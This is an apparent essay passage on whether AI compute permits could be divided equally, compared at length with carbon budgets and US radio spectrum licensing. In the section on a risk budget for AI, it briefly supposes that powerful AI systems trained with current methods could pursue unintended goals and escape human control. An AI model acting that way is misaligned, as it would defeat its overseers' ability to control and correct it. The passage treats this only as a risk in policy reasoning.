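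Mathie's replies are persuasive if one already agrees with Beitz that a country's natural resources are a matter of luck, but much less so if one believes that Norway owns its oil. He accepts that his defence may require Beitz's full principle, which would also redistribute oil and metals, and that many supporters of equal shares will be unwilling to go that far. Blomfield, on the other side of the debate, makes a similar point. She asks why Britain owns the shale gas beneath it if Brazil doesn't own its forests' capacity to absorb carbon. In her later chapter, *Sharing the Global Emissions Budget* (2019), she concludes that defenders of equal shares can't avoid the general question of who has rights to the world's resources.

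Mathie suggests, but doesn't develop, an argument that requires people to give up much less of what they believe about borders. A foreigner can use the capacity of a Brazilian forest without entering Brazil or removing anything from it, which nobody could do with a diamond mine. This difference might justify sharing the forest's capacity equally while leaving the mine to the state.

### Why divide emissions separately?

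Suppose two sisters inherit a piano and some savings. They have equal claims to the estate, and neither made any of it, but it would be odd to insist that each get half of the piano. One can take the piano and the other a larger part of the savings.

Simon Caney, a political theorist, made a similar point about emissions in 2012. He argued that justice concerns each person's total package of goods, so there is no reason to have a separate rule for one of them. This is an objection to premise 4, because even if nobody has a stronger claim to the absorptive capacity, it does not follow that everyone should get an equal share.

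Caney adds that other goods can replace emission permits. Solar panels can supply the heat and electricity people want, and people can accept fewer permits in return for more of something else, such as income. Suppose one woman has permits for 2 tonnes and cheap solar power, and another has permits for 8 tonnes and a house that only coal can heat. If their lives go equally well overall, Caney would see nothing unfair in the difference. Armstrong takes the same view of natural resources in general, calling them "tremendously important, but nothing special".

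The first of Torpman's two replies is that some emissions currently have no substitute, because nobody can live without food and water, and growing food and moving water still produce greenhouse gases. He concedes that this doesn't establish equal shares. It would support a guaranteed minimum for everyone, but the remaining permits could still be divided very unequally.

His second reply is that permits are a poor tool for correcting other inequalities, because officials would have to know what everyone owns and needs, and how well each person can turn emissions into a better life. Dividing permits equally and reducing the remaining inequality through taxes would be easier. Torpman describes equal shares as a local principle, meant for one problem and compatible with other principles elsewhere. He also thinks that governments can agree on emissions more easily if they don't have to settle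 trade and poverty at the same meeting.

This shows that equal shares need not do harm if the taxes follow, but it doesn't show why the first step should be equal. If money can correct the result of an equal division, it can also correct that of an auction or any other simple rule. If the taxes never come, the poor would have been better off with a division that favoured them than with an equal one. Torpman claims only to have answered the objections, not to have proved that equal shares are better than the alternatives.

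McLaughlin defends equal shares on different grounds. Many people think the countries that industrialised first have used more than their fair share of the world's sinks and owe something to the others. Bolivia put a proposal along these lines to the United Nations in 2009. But if Caney is right that it makes no sense to speak of a fair distribution of emissions alone, then it makes no sense to accuse any country of exceeding its fair share of the sinks. McLaughlin notes that Caney's own earlier work on who should pay for climate change relied on fair shares.

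Caney's supporters could try to calculate each country's share from its overall wealth, but McLaughlin thinks this would be unworkable. The shares would change every year as countries grew richer or gained access to clean energy. For much of the nineteenth century, most poor countries lacked the industry to turn extra room in the sinks into a better life, so it is hard to say what share would have made them equal. An equal share per person avoids these problems.

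McLaughlin shows that anyone who wants to assign blame for past emissions needs some benchmark, but not that the benchmark must be equal shares. Shares based on past use would not work, because no country could exceed them, but a fixed minimum for basic needs plus some rule for dividing the rest might. He leaves this possibility open and presents equal shares as a practical rule that egalitarians could accept because countries with high past emissions also tend to be rich.

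Caney's objection also affects the comparison between emissions and compute. If fairness concerns people's whole package of goods, a permit to emit belongs in that package because its owner can use or sell it, and the same is true of a house or a compute permit. The fact that nobody made the atmosphere would then not justify equal shares of emissions. It would also be wrong to dismiss a claim to compute permits just because a rule created them, since a permit worth $20,000 makes its holder $20,000 better off wherever it came from.

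Armstrong still allows people special claims to resources they have improved, so a company that builds a chip may have a claim to keep it that it could not have for part of the atmosphere.

### The premises applied to compute

Premise 1 is false of chips, so the argument can apply only to compute permits, which governments create. Governments also create emission permits, but those ration the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions, which existed before any government did. Whether a cap on AI compute rests on anything similar is a separate question.

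Premise 3 is true of compute permits whenever the cap binds, but the rivalry works differently over time. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a tonne from 1920 still takes up room today. Computation leaves no such residue, so under an annual cap, a training run in one year does not reduce what anyone may do in the next. McLaughlin's argument from past overuse therefore barely applies to compute. A country that trained enormous models before the cap might have gained a lead that others resent, but it would not have used up any of their share.

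Premise 4 is weaker for compute than for emissions. Torpman could say that nobody can live without emitting, but people can live without running an AI chip, and they can benefit from AI without holding permits. A clinic in Kenya can use a model that runs in a data centre in Finland, and it may care much more about the price and quality of the service than about who holds the permits. This makes it harder to defend dividing compute separately from other goods, although permits could still be valuable to people who would only sell them.

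Premise 2 does not need premise 1 if something else supports it. Companies that already own chips might claim the permits because the cap would otherwise make their machines less useful. A state that had to give up more compute than others to join the agreement might claim a larger allocation in return. If claims like these fail, nobody has a stronger claim to the permits than anyone else, even though somebody made every chip the permits cover.

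## Is the limit on emissions natural, and does an AI cap rest on a limit like it?

Emission permits seem easier to divide equally than compute permits because they ration something that existed before any government, although people partly choose how many permits there are. That number usually comes from a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying below a stated temperature. People choose the temperature and the chance, and physics determines how much carbon dioxide is compatible with them. People would choose the level of an AI cap too, so the comparison depends on whether anything like that physics would also help determine the level.

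### Why tonnes of carbon dioxide add up

The Earth warms roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, because two effects nearly cancel, as Pierrehumbert (2013) explains in *Cumulative Carbon and Just Allocation of the Global Carbon Commons*. The more carbon dioxide the ocean has slowly absorbed, the smaller the fraction it takes up of the next tonne, so later tonnes leave more in the air. But each tonne added to the air traps slightly less extra heat than the one before. Raising the concentration from 280 to 560 parts per million warms the planet about as much as raising it from 560 to 1,120.

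In Pierrehumbert's model, temperatures over the following centuries would be almost the same whether people released all their carbon dioxide in a single year or over many decades. Once emissions stop, the temperature stays roughly level for about a thousand years. The deep ocean keeps drawing carbon dioxide out of the air, which would cool the surface, but this is roughly offset because the deep ocean also warms up and so takes less heat from the surface.

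A tonne of carbon dioxide from Lagos warms the world as much as a tonne from Los Angeles, and it matters little which was emitted first, so anyone can work out a country's contribution by adding up its tonnes. Pierrehumbert calls the total that people can emit within the limit the Carbon Commons, but he warns against thinking of it as a fishery. Fish breed, so boats can take a sustainable catch every year. No yearly amount of carbon dioxide is sustainable in this way, and emissions have to fall almost to zero before the total passes the limit.

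### From a temperature to a budget

To calculate a budget, scientists work backwards from the warming they want to allow:

budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne − allowance for feedbacks

The full method also includes any delayed warming after emissions stop, for which the central estimate is about zero.

Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimates that people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026 and have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C from 2016 to 2025, and other gases will probably add 0.10 °C, which leaves 0.16 °C. Carbon dioxide causes about 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes, so 0.16 °C allows roughly 360 billion tonnes. That amount counts from the middle of the decade, and people emitted about 213 billion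 tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Feedbacks such as thawing permafrost reduce it by another 7 billion. The remainder is close to Forster's 130 billion, allowing for rounding.

Accepting a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C is also a choice. The central estimate is 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, with a likely range of about 0.27 to 0.63 °C. People who want better odds have to plan for the possibility that the true value is high. At 0.63 °C per trillion tonnes, the remaining 0.16 °C allows only about 250 billion tonnes from the middle of the decade instead of 360 billion, and nearly all of that has already been emitted. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives a budget of 30 billion tonnes for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Raising the required chance from 50% to 83% cuts the budget by more than three quarters without any change in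 the climate.

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C at 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020. Forster's estimate for 2026 is 370 billion tonnes lower. Emissions in between account for about 250 billion of the difference. Another 100 billion comes from newer models and scenarios, which show more warming as countries clean up the air pollution that reflects sunlight. Most of the rest is due to temperatures being higher than scientists had expected.

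The Global Carbon Project, an international research group, produced the newest annual update. Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports the group's budgets from the start of 2027. The table compares them with those in the group's previous edition, in billions of tonnes. The last column assumes that emissions continue at 43.3 billion tonnes a year, the 2026 total projected in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

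| Warming limit | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Years left at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 170 | 150 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 °C | 525 | 510 | 12 |
| 2 °C | 1,055 | 1,035 | 24 |

Each extra tenth of a degree of allowed warming adds roughly 180 billion tonnes to the carbon budget, or about four years of emissions. The budgets fell by only 15 to 20 billion tonnes in a year when people emitted 43 billion, so the scientists must have revised their estimates upwards. Forster's budget for 1.5 °C did not fall between the 2025 and 2026 reports. According to Climate Change Tracker, the new assessment found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which offset most of the year's emissions.

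### What physics leaves open

Physics determines how much warming a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes, but the emissions budget also depends on whether governments aim for 1.5 or 2 °C and whether they accept an even chance of meeting that target. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C, but they did not specify a probability, so the agreement doesn't imply a single budget.

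Governments also affect the size of the carbon dioxide budget by how far they cut methane and other pollutants. Those choices could raise or lower it by about 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the entire remaining budget for limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

Pierrehumbert acknowledges the element of choice, writing that people must settle the maximum tolerable warming "by a process of negotiation" before anyone can calculate the size of the commons. For the sake of discussion, he assumes a limit that gives an even chance of keeping warming within 2 °C, which allows about a trillion tonnes of carbon in total, or 3.7 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. On this basis, and counting all past emissions, he finds that North America exceeded its fair share in 1970. A higher temperature limit would make the total larger and the date later, so who has overused the commons also depends partly on the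 limit people choose.

The budget can also run out while the sinks still work. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that in September the United Nations declared that the world would miss the 1.5 °C target within years. None of the 1.5 °C budget will then be left to divide, but the oceans and forests will still absorb carbon dioxide, and each further tonne will still cause about as much warming as the last.

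So the capacity to absorb emissions exists before any rule, but governments choose the size of the carbon budget that people would share. Critics of equal compute shares therefore can't just object that governments would choose the size of the compute cap too. They would have to show that the compute cap rests on that choice alone, with no natural basis like the oceans, the forests and the steady relation between tonnes emitted and warming.

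### A risk budget for AI

Researchers who favour limits on AI describe a problem that resembles overuse of a commons. Scher and colleagues write that companies racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, are stuck in a "collective action problem" if they worry about catastrophe. Each might prefer that everyone stop, but a company that stops alone only lets the others get ahead. The treaty draft would limit single runs and research, but it does not derive a total amount of acceptable development that countries could share. The argument that follows is therefore a reconstruction of the best case a supporter of equal shares could make.

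Some frontier training runs carry a small chance of catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful system. The harm could reach people everywhere, including those who never used AI. The world can bear only so much of this danger, and people would be just as vulnerable to it without regulation. Each frontier run uses up some of that capacity. If American companies use most of it, Indian companies can't train comparable systems without pushing everyone past the limit. A cap on compute would reflect a limit that already existed, as a carbon budget does. And because nobody made this capacity, nobody would have a stronger claim to it than anyone else.

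Probability theory gives this argument some support. Suppose people will accept a 1% total chance of catastrophe, and each frontier run independently carries a 0.1% chance. The chance of getting through ten runs safely is 0.999^10, or about 99%, so ten runs use up the allowance. Small independent risks can be added almost exactly, much as tonnes of emissions can. Companies could hold permits for tenths of a percent of risk, and a careful company whose runs carried half the usual risk could do twice as many with the same permits.

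People would have to choose the 1%, just as they have to choose a temperature for the carbon budget. The argument therefore combines fact and decision in the same way, if its factual part is sound.

### Whether the risks of separate runs add up

The calculation above assumes that each run's risk is independent. Scher and colleagues worry most about a danger that the runs would share, namely that current training methods tend to produce systems with goals people didn't intend. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every sufficiently powerful system built with these methods would escape human control. The first such run would carry the full 10% risk, and the next hundred would add almost nothing, because they would all succeed or fail for the same reason. A second country that trained the same kind of system would use up hardly any of the risk the world is willing to tolerate.

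The size of each run also matters. A single run of 10^26 FLOP uses as much compute as a hundred runs of 10^24, but perhaps only the large run produces a system capable enough to be dangerous. By contrast, a hundred people who emit one tonne each warm the planet as much as one person who emits a hundred tonnes. If danger begins only above a certain run size, a per-run threshold is the sensible rule, and a laboratory that stays below it does not reduce the amount of compute others can safely use.

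Some training runs might reduce the total risk, for example by producing a model that finds security flaws before criminals do. Others might add more risk than they pose directly, because a rival's progress puts pressure on every developer to be less careful. Climate accounting can subtract the tonnes of carbon dioxide that some activities remove from the tonnes that others emit. Nobody has a comparable unit for measuring how much one laboratory's run affects another's caution.

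A risky training run that ends safely, unlike past emissions, does no lasting damage for later runs to add to. Some danger may remain, because someone could still steal or misuse the finished model. But that danger depends on who holds the model and what safeguards they use, and deleting every copy would end most of it.

Adding up compute makes more sense for the world's total stock of chips. More chips can run more copies of an AI system at once, so they can automate more jobs and research, whichever country they are in. If societies can adapt only so fast, every data centre adds to the strain. Plan A's ceilings on the growth of compute and robots fit this version of the argument better than a budget for training runs does. But the limit would be on the pace of change, and societies can raise it by retraining workers or writing better laws. That limit is partly natural, because people need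 time to learn and to trust new institutions, but it is much less fixed than ocean chemistry.

### Harm per FLOP

A risk budget also requires an estimate of how much harm a given amount of compute could cause. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They propose a low threshold because of this uncertainty and because setting it too high could do enormous harm. The threshold is a margin of safety, and they do not present it as the result of a calculation.

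Existing estimates of the overall danger from AI can't be converted into a risk per FLOP, because they are judgements about where AI development as a whole will lead. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. Somebody who believes in a 10% risk from superintelligence could consistently put the risk from a run of 10^24 FLOP at zero, a millionth or 1%.

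A defender could point out that the climate relation doesn't measure harm either. It links tonnes of emissions to degrees of warming, and people still have to judge how bad each degree would be. On this view, an AI cap needs only a steady relation between compute and capability, and people could then decide how much capability to risk. Developers have found that models improve fairly predictably with more compute, which narrows the gap between the two cases, but the finding assumes that the training method stays the same, which is a major condition.

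### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their treaty took effect, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could be much more capable than one trained with that amount when they wrote the draft. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that regulators would have to keep lowering a compute threshold to cover the same dangerous capabilities.

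Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. Then a cap held at 10^24 FLOP from 2026 to 2030 would end up allowing capabilities that took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, sixteen times the cap, in 2026. To keep capability constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap by more than 90%. Better safety methods, on the other hand, could make each run less dangerous and justify a higher cap. Technical progress doesn't change how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes.

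The defender's best response is to define the budget in units of risk and treat FLOP only as a rough measure of that risk. Regulators could update the conversion each year, and they could adjust it for each developer's safeguards, as Christoph's risk-weighted permits would. Climate policy similarly converts methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. But Pierrehumbert thinks this leads to seriously mistaken policies, because methane breaks down after about twelve years while the effects of carbon dioxide last for millennia. If a common unit can mislead even for two well-understood gases, one for AI risk would be far less reliable.

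Carbon budgets also change every year, as the defender might add, but most of those changes are better estimates of a relation that stays the same. Better algorithms change the relation itself, so even a perfect measurement of risk per FLOP would soon be out of date. The nearest climate parallel is methane's effect on the carbon dioxide budget, which depends on what people do in the future, but scientists can say how much budget a given cut in methane would free up.

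### What the spread of thresholds shows

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling frontier AI. Four of them would ban training a model with more than a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At the utilisation assumed earlier, a thousand H100s would take about eighty years to reach the highest limit. The thresholds for licensing or monitoring vary just as widely, from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP.

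One of the plans at 10^27 FLOP is *A Narrow Path* (2025), whose lead author is Andrea Miotti. In 2023, he and Akash Wasil proposed reserving all runs above 10^24 FLOP for a single joint institution. The two proposals may be consistent, because frontier runs grew much larger in between and the plans contain different safeguards. But a thousandfold change in two years is hard to explain as a better estimate of a fixed natural quantity.

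These limits apply to single runs, so they are not direct evidence about the size of any total, but they do show wide disagreement about where danger begins. Carbon budgets also vary widely, so this disagreement alone does not show that the limit is arbitrary. Counting from the start of 2026, the carbon budget is 30 billion tonnes for an 83% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C and 1,055 billion tonnes, 35 times as much, for a 50% chance of limiting it to 2 °C.

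But climate scientists can explain why their budgets vary. Nearly all of that factor of 35 comes from the choice of temperature and probability. When both are the same, the budgets differ much less. For an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, counted from the same date, Forster gives 130 billion tonnes and the Global Carbon Project gives 170 billion. Someone who disagrees with a budget can therefore say whether they dispute the goal or the science.

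One group might set an AI threshold at 10^24 FLOP because it thinks dangerous capabilities start there, because it accepts less risk than other groups, or because it expects algorithms to improve. Another might allow 10^27 because it relies more on licences and inspections at lower levels. No formula converts a tolerable risk of 1% into a number of FLOP, so nobody can tell how much of the thousandfold difference comes from each reason.

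### Uncertain limits and invented ones

The defender can reply that a limit can be real even when its size is uncertain. A frozen lake can bear only so much weight, even if nobody has measured the ice and people's guesses differ by a factor of a thousand. The history of the climate debate supports this reply. Agarwal and Narain demanded equal shares of the Earth's sinks in 1991, almost two decades before scientists established the near-linear relation between total emissions and warming. If their argument was good then, it can't have depended on knowing the exact size of the budget.

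This is a convincing answer to the objections based on the missing measurements and the spread of thresholds, since both could reflect how young the subject is. It is also a reason for caution, because people who don't know where a limit is should stay well short of it.

The reply is weaker against the other two objections. In 1991 scientists already knew that carbon dioxide builds up in the air, mixes around the world and warms the planet wherever it comes from. They were unsure of the amounts, but they knew that everyone's emissions went into the same total. It is unclear whether separate AI runs add to a common total at all. Ice can break because too many people stand on it together, or because one person drives a truck onto it. Both limits are natural, but only the first gives people a shared allowance to divide. If the danger comes from single AI systems above some level of capability,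 the limit is of the second kind, and developers who stay below that level aren't using up a share of anything.

A real limit may also leave nothing to divide. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they want to prevent superintelligence until researchers have solved the main safety problems. Everyone's allowance for training runs that might produce it would be zero. Similarly, once scientists include all the main uncertainties, the carbon budget for a high chance of keeping warming below a low limit is already negative, and equal shares of it would be equal duties to remove carbon dioxide from the air. But an AI cap that ruled out the dangerous runs would leave permits only for training that people consider safe, and such training uses up little of the tolerable risk that was supposed to make permits scarce.

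## Is radio spectrum a natural resource or a product of its rules?

Radio frequencies are harder to classify than the atmosphere. Governments have rationed them for about a century, and an international treaty describes them as limited natural resources, but broadcasting does not use them up. Critics have argued since the 1950s that governments are actually rationing permission to operate equipment, which would make a radio licence much like a compute permit. Most of this argument took place in the United States, whose government has also tried several ways of allocating licences.

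### What interference is

The frequency of a radio wave is the rate at which it oscillates. A station at 100 megahertz sends out waves that oscillate 100 million times a second, and a radio tuned to the station responds mainly to waves at that frequency. The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that people can use to communicate. *Supercommons* (Werbach, 2003) puts the range at roughly 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz.

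If two stations in one town transmit on the same frequency, their waves pass through each other unchanged. Interference arises in the radio receiver, which picks up both signals and may not be able to separate them. Werbach, a legal scholar, points out that a mobile phone of his day could pick up a clear conversation where a device from 1960 would have produced only static. The number of stations a town can have therefore depends partly on the receivers its residents use.

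Using a radio frequency does not deplete it. When one station stops broadcasting, another can start a second later and the frequency will work just as well. Unused time on a frequency also cannot be saved for later. In both respects, a frequency is more like computation than like the atmosphere.

### How the United States came to license radio

Anyone could transmit until 1912, when Congress began to require licences. Radio then mainly served ships. Commercial broadcasters appeared in the 1920s and began to interfere with each other's signals, and Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, tried to use the licences to keep their signals apart. Werbach recounts that courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that Hoover's department could issue licences but not refuse or restrict them. For several months afterwards, stations fought over frequencies.

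In November 1926 a Chicago judge ordered another station to move away from the frequency of WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, because WGN had used it first. If other courts had followed him, broadcasters might have acquired frequencies by being the first to use them, as homesteaders acquired land by settling on it.

Congress stopped this within weeks. A resolution of December 1926, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, required licence applicants to waive any claim, based on earlier use, to a wavelength or to "the use of the ether". The Radio Act of February 1927 kept this waiver and set up a commission to decide who could broadcast, on what frequency, at what power and at what hours. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over the job in 1934.

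The official justification for the FCC's powers was scarcity. The Supreme Court upheld those powers in 1943, after the broadcaster NBC challenged them, on the premise that there was "a fixed natural limitation" on how many stations could operate without interfering with one another (quoted in Hazlett, Porter and Smith, *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, 2009).

The Court took this reasoning further in *Red Lion* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give him airtime to reply. The station said the order violated its freedom of speech, but the Court disagreed. It feared that without regulation there would be "a cacophony of competing voices". If a hundred people want to broadcast and there is room for ten, it reasoned, all hundred may have the same right to a licence, but ninety must go without.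 The ten hold their frequencies partly on behalf of everyone else, so the government may require them to carry other people's views.

The Court followed the equal-share argument almost to its conclusion. It accepted that spectrum was scarce and that nobody had a stronger claim to it than anyone else. It even said the government could have made would-be broadcasters take turns, each with part of the day or week. But Congress had given a few stations the whole day, and the Court thought the stations' duties to the public were an acceptable substitute for shares of airtime.

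### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase had attacked the scarcity reasoning ten years earlier, in an article on the FCC. He began by observing that land, labour and capital are also scarce, yet nobody concludes from this alone that a government commission must allocate them. Anything worth paying for is normally scarce, and prices usually determine who gets it.

Coase blamed the radio chaos of the 1920s on a lack of enforceable rights. If nobody could keep others off a field, several farmers might plant it at once and ruin each other's crops. The field would be no scarcer than before, and the remedy would be to decide who owned it.

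Coase then asked what a right to a frequency would be a right to. Musical notes are frequencies of sound and colours are frequencies of light, yet nobody had thought it necessary to create property in either. He wrote that the FCC gives out "the right to use a piece of equipment" to transmit signals in a particular way. Werbach explains that Coase needed this step because officials described the spectrum as a public trust, and Americans would no more sell a public treasure than they would sell the Grand Canyon. If the FCC was only permitting people to use equipment, selling those permissions would not mean selling a public treasure.

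The government would still have to define these permissions, but Coase saw that it could do so without choosing who received them. The FCC did both, choosing recipients through hearings in which applicants argued that they were the most deserving. It could instead have sold the licences to the highest bidders, as the law student Leo Herzel had suggested in 1951. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes Coase's list of possible users of a single frequency, which includes the police, a taxi company, an oil company and a film studio that wants to keep in touch with its stars. Coase thought prices would be especially useful when there were so many different uses to compare.

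Coase wanted licence holders to be free to rearrange their rights. Two stations could split the hours, or one could pay the other to reduce its power. Some interference would remain because removing it would cost more than it was worth. Coase thought the aim "should be to maximize output", whereas regulators often tried to minimise interference.

According to *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003), the article also contains the first statement of what economists now call the Coase theorem. In its usual form, the theorem holds that if people can bargain at no cost, a resource ends up in its most valuable use whoever owns it at the start. Suppose an evening slot is worth $100,000 to a music station and $60,000 to a taxi company. If the station gets the licence, it will keep it. If the taxi company gets it, the station will buy it for between $60,000 and $100,000. Listeners hear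 music either way, but the taxi company is at least $60,000 richer in the second case.

Coase's argument concerns how people use a right and leaves open who should profit from it, so it is no objection to equal claims. A government that accepted the whole argument could still divide the licences equally among all citizens and let them sell their shares.

The difficulty would be the cost of bargaining, which Coase himself took very seriously. If the government divided a band of 20 megahertz among 340 million Americans, each would get about 0.06 hertz. An AM station needs around 10,000 hertz, so it would have to buy the shares of about 170,000 people before it could broadcast.

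### "No such thing as spectrum"

Coase still thought that somebody usually had to have exclusive use of a frequency. Werbach and others go further and argue that even the scarcity depends largely on equipment and rules. Werbach writes that "there is no such thing as spectrum", only transmitters, receivers and the waves between them. Dividing radio by frequency was a design choice. Marconi's first transmitters sent signals across many frequencies at once, so only one could work in an area at a time. He later found that tuning each transmitter and its receiver to their own frequency let several pairs operate in the same area at once.

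There are other ways to fit signals together. In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs published a formula for the most information that a channel can carry:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

Bandwidth here means the width of the signal's frequency range. Suppose a signal occupies 1 megahertz and is fifteen times as strong as the background noise. Since log₂(16) is 4, the channel can carry 4 megabits a second. The sender can get the same rate by spreading the signal over 4 megahertz and making it only as strong as the noise, since log₂(2) is 1. With this technique, which engineers call spread spectrum, the signal on any one frequency is a fifteenth as strong as before, so it is much less likely to interfere with someone else's.

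Werbach adds that radios can relay each other's messages, so a new device supplies some capacity as well as using some. He also cites a survey that found that two-thirds of the most desirable frequencies were available for sharing at peak hours in a dense city. Licensees had exclusive rights to frequencies that were unused most of the time. The range of usable frequencies was five thousand times as wide in 2003 as in 1927.

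In *Overcoming Agoraphobia* (1998), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler suggested that radio could work like the roads. Anyone may buy a car and drive it under the rules of the road, and governments do not sell a few companies the exclusive right to drive. He saw exclusive channels as a habit left over from older broadcasting equipment. Wi-Fi already works as he proposed, because the FCC leaves some bands unlicensed and lets anyone use them with a device that meets its technical standards.

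### Why users still get in each other's way

Defenders of property rights reply that sharing has limits. *A Case for Property Rights in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that a given space can carry only so much information, and that people will overuse a frequency if nobody can exclude others.

Shannon's formula partly supports them. A simple receiver treats another sender's signal as noise. If a second sender starts using the same 4 megahertz at the same strength, the noise doubles, and each sender can carry only about 2.3 megabits a second instead of 4. Together they carry more than one did alone, but the first loses over 40% of its speed. Better receivers can recover some of that loss, but Werbach concedes that nobody knows whether capacity can keep pace with the number of users. His own proposal would let anyone transmit anywhere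 and hold careless users liable for the harm they cause, so he too expects disputes.

Hazlett and colleagues, who favour private ownership, add that a commons still needs a regulator to choose which bands to open and how powerful the devices may be, and that the regulator can choose wrongly. In their view, commons theorists compare imperfect markets with an imaginary government that manages frequencies at no cost.

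Property rights in radio are also difficult to define. The Cato Institute, which supports them, says a frequency right could have as many as seven dimensions, compared with two or three for land. Matheson and Morris (2016) propose defining each right by place, time, frequency and signal direction. Two people could then own the same frequency in the same town at the same hour, as long as their beams pointed in different directions. The number of rights would depend on how finely the regulator divided each dimension.

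Coase doesn't clearly belong to either camp. *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that his reasoning supports a mix of licensed and unlicensed bands, because he wanted to compare the actual costs of each arrangement.

The engineers are right that nature sets no fixed number of stations, contrary to what the Supreme Court assumed in 1943. But with the radios people own at any given time, one person's signal can interfere with another's. In 2021 mobile companies bid about $81 billion for exclusive licences in a single American auction, even though Wi-Fi, which needs no such licence, had been in homes for two decades. They would not have paid that much if interference were not a real problem. Part of the price may still reflect scarcity created by regulation rather than interference. Hazlett and colleagues complain that the FCC creates "artificial scarcity" by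 releasing too few frequencies to mobile networks.

### What a licensee owns

American law has not settled what spectrum is. Section 301 of the Communications Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy*, provides for the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods. A licence creates no right beyond its own terms. Section 304, in the U.S. Code's *Telecommunications*, still requires applicants to waive any claim based on previous use. Until 1982 the waiver covered claims to the "ether", a substance physicists had rejected decades earlier. Congress then changed the word to "electromagnetic spectrum", but applicants continued to waive the same claims.

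In practice, licensees have more control than this suggests. The FCC renews most licences. It has to approve transfers, but Hazlett and colleagues note that radio and television stations were already being bought and sold with their licences when Coase wrote. Mobile companies can now largely choose their own technology and services. Investors will pay billions for these licences, even though they fall well short of ownership.

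### What the public got

The Radio Act had divided the country into five zones, and in 1928 Congress amended it to declare that the people of all five were "entitled to equality of radio broadcasting service". The commission had to give each zone an equal allocation of licences, frequencies, hours and transmitter power, and then divide each zone's allocation among its states by population. If a zone had too few applicants to fill its share, the commission could lend the remainder to other zones for ninety days at a time.

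The magazine Radio Broadcast showed that four of the five zones had almost equal populations, but the fifth zone, in the West, had far fewer people and about thirteen times the area of the first, in the Northeast. The same total transmitter power could not serve both zones equally well.

The commission also struggled to enforce the quotas, which it counted in units based on factors such as a station's power and hours. In the 1930s the trade magazine Broadcasting reported that Illinois was 12.24 units over its quota of 22.50, up from 11.15 over the year before, while Pennsylvania was 7.34 units short of its 27.63. Engineers called the amendment unworkable, and Congress repealed it in 1936.

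Even this scheme gave equal parts to regions, and no citizen received a frequency. Citizens benefited from public airwaves mainly through the duties that broadcasters owed them. Since 1927, for example, a station that gives airtime to one candidate for office has had to offer the same opportunity to the others. The right of reply that the Court upheld in *Red Lion* was part of the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues from more than one side. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

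In the 1980s the FCC awarded many mobile phone licences by lottery. A lottery treats applicants equally in that each has the same chance, but the winners keep everything. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million.

People objected to giving radio licences away almost from the start. Hazlett, in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*, finds objections from Congress, the White House, the press and the commission that issued the licences. Congress allowed auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million, and by the end of 2008 the FCC had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion. The government kept the money for its budget rather than dividing it equally among Americans, which would have given each about $170.

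The unlicensed bands come closest to an equal right of use. Anyone may transmit there, but nobody is guaranteed a set amount of capacity, and a neighbour with more devices can take more.

### Radio licences and compute permits

The usefulness of a radio frequency or a unit of compute depends on the techniques people use. If a regulator divides a fixed quantity of either among claimants, the usefulness of each share will change as those techniques change.

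The legal form of a radio licence would also suit compute. A government could issue permits for limited periods and require companies to waive any claim based on the chips they already ran, much as Congress did with broadcasters. Companies would keep their chips, as broadcasters kept their transmitters. Such a waiver would set aside claims from past use without showing that they were unfair. WGN had built up an audience on its frequency, and a company that bought chips before anyone proposed a cap could make a similar claim.

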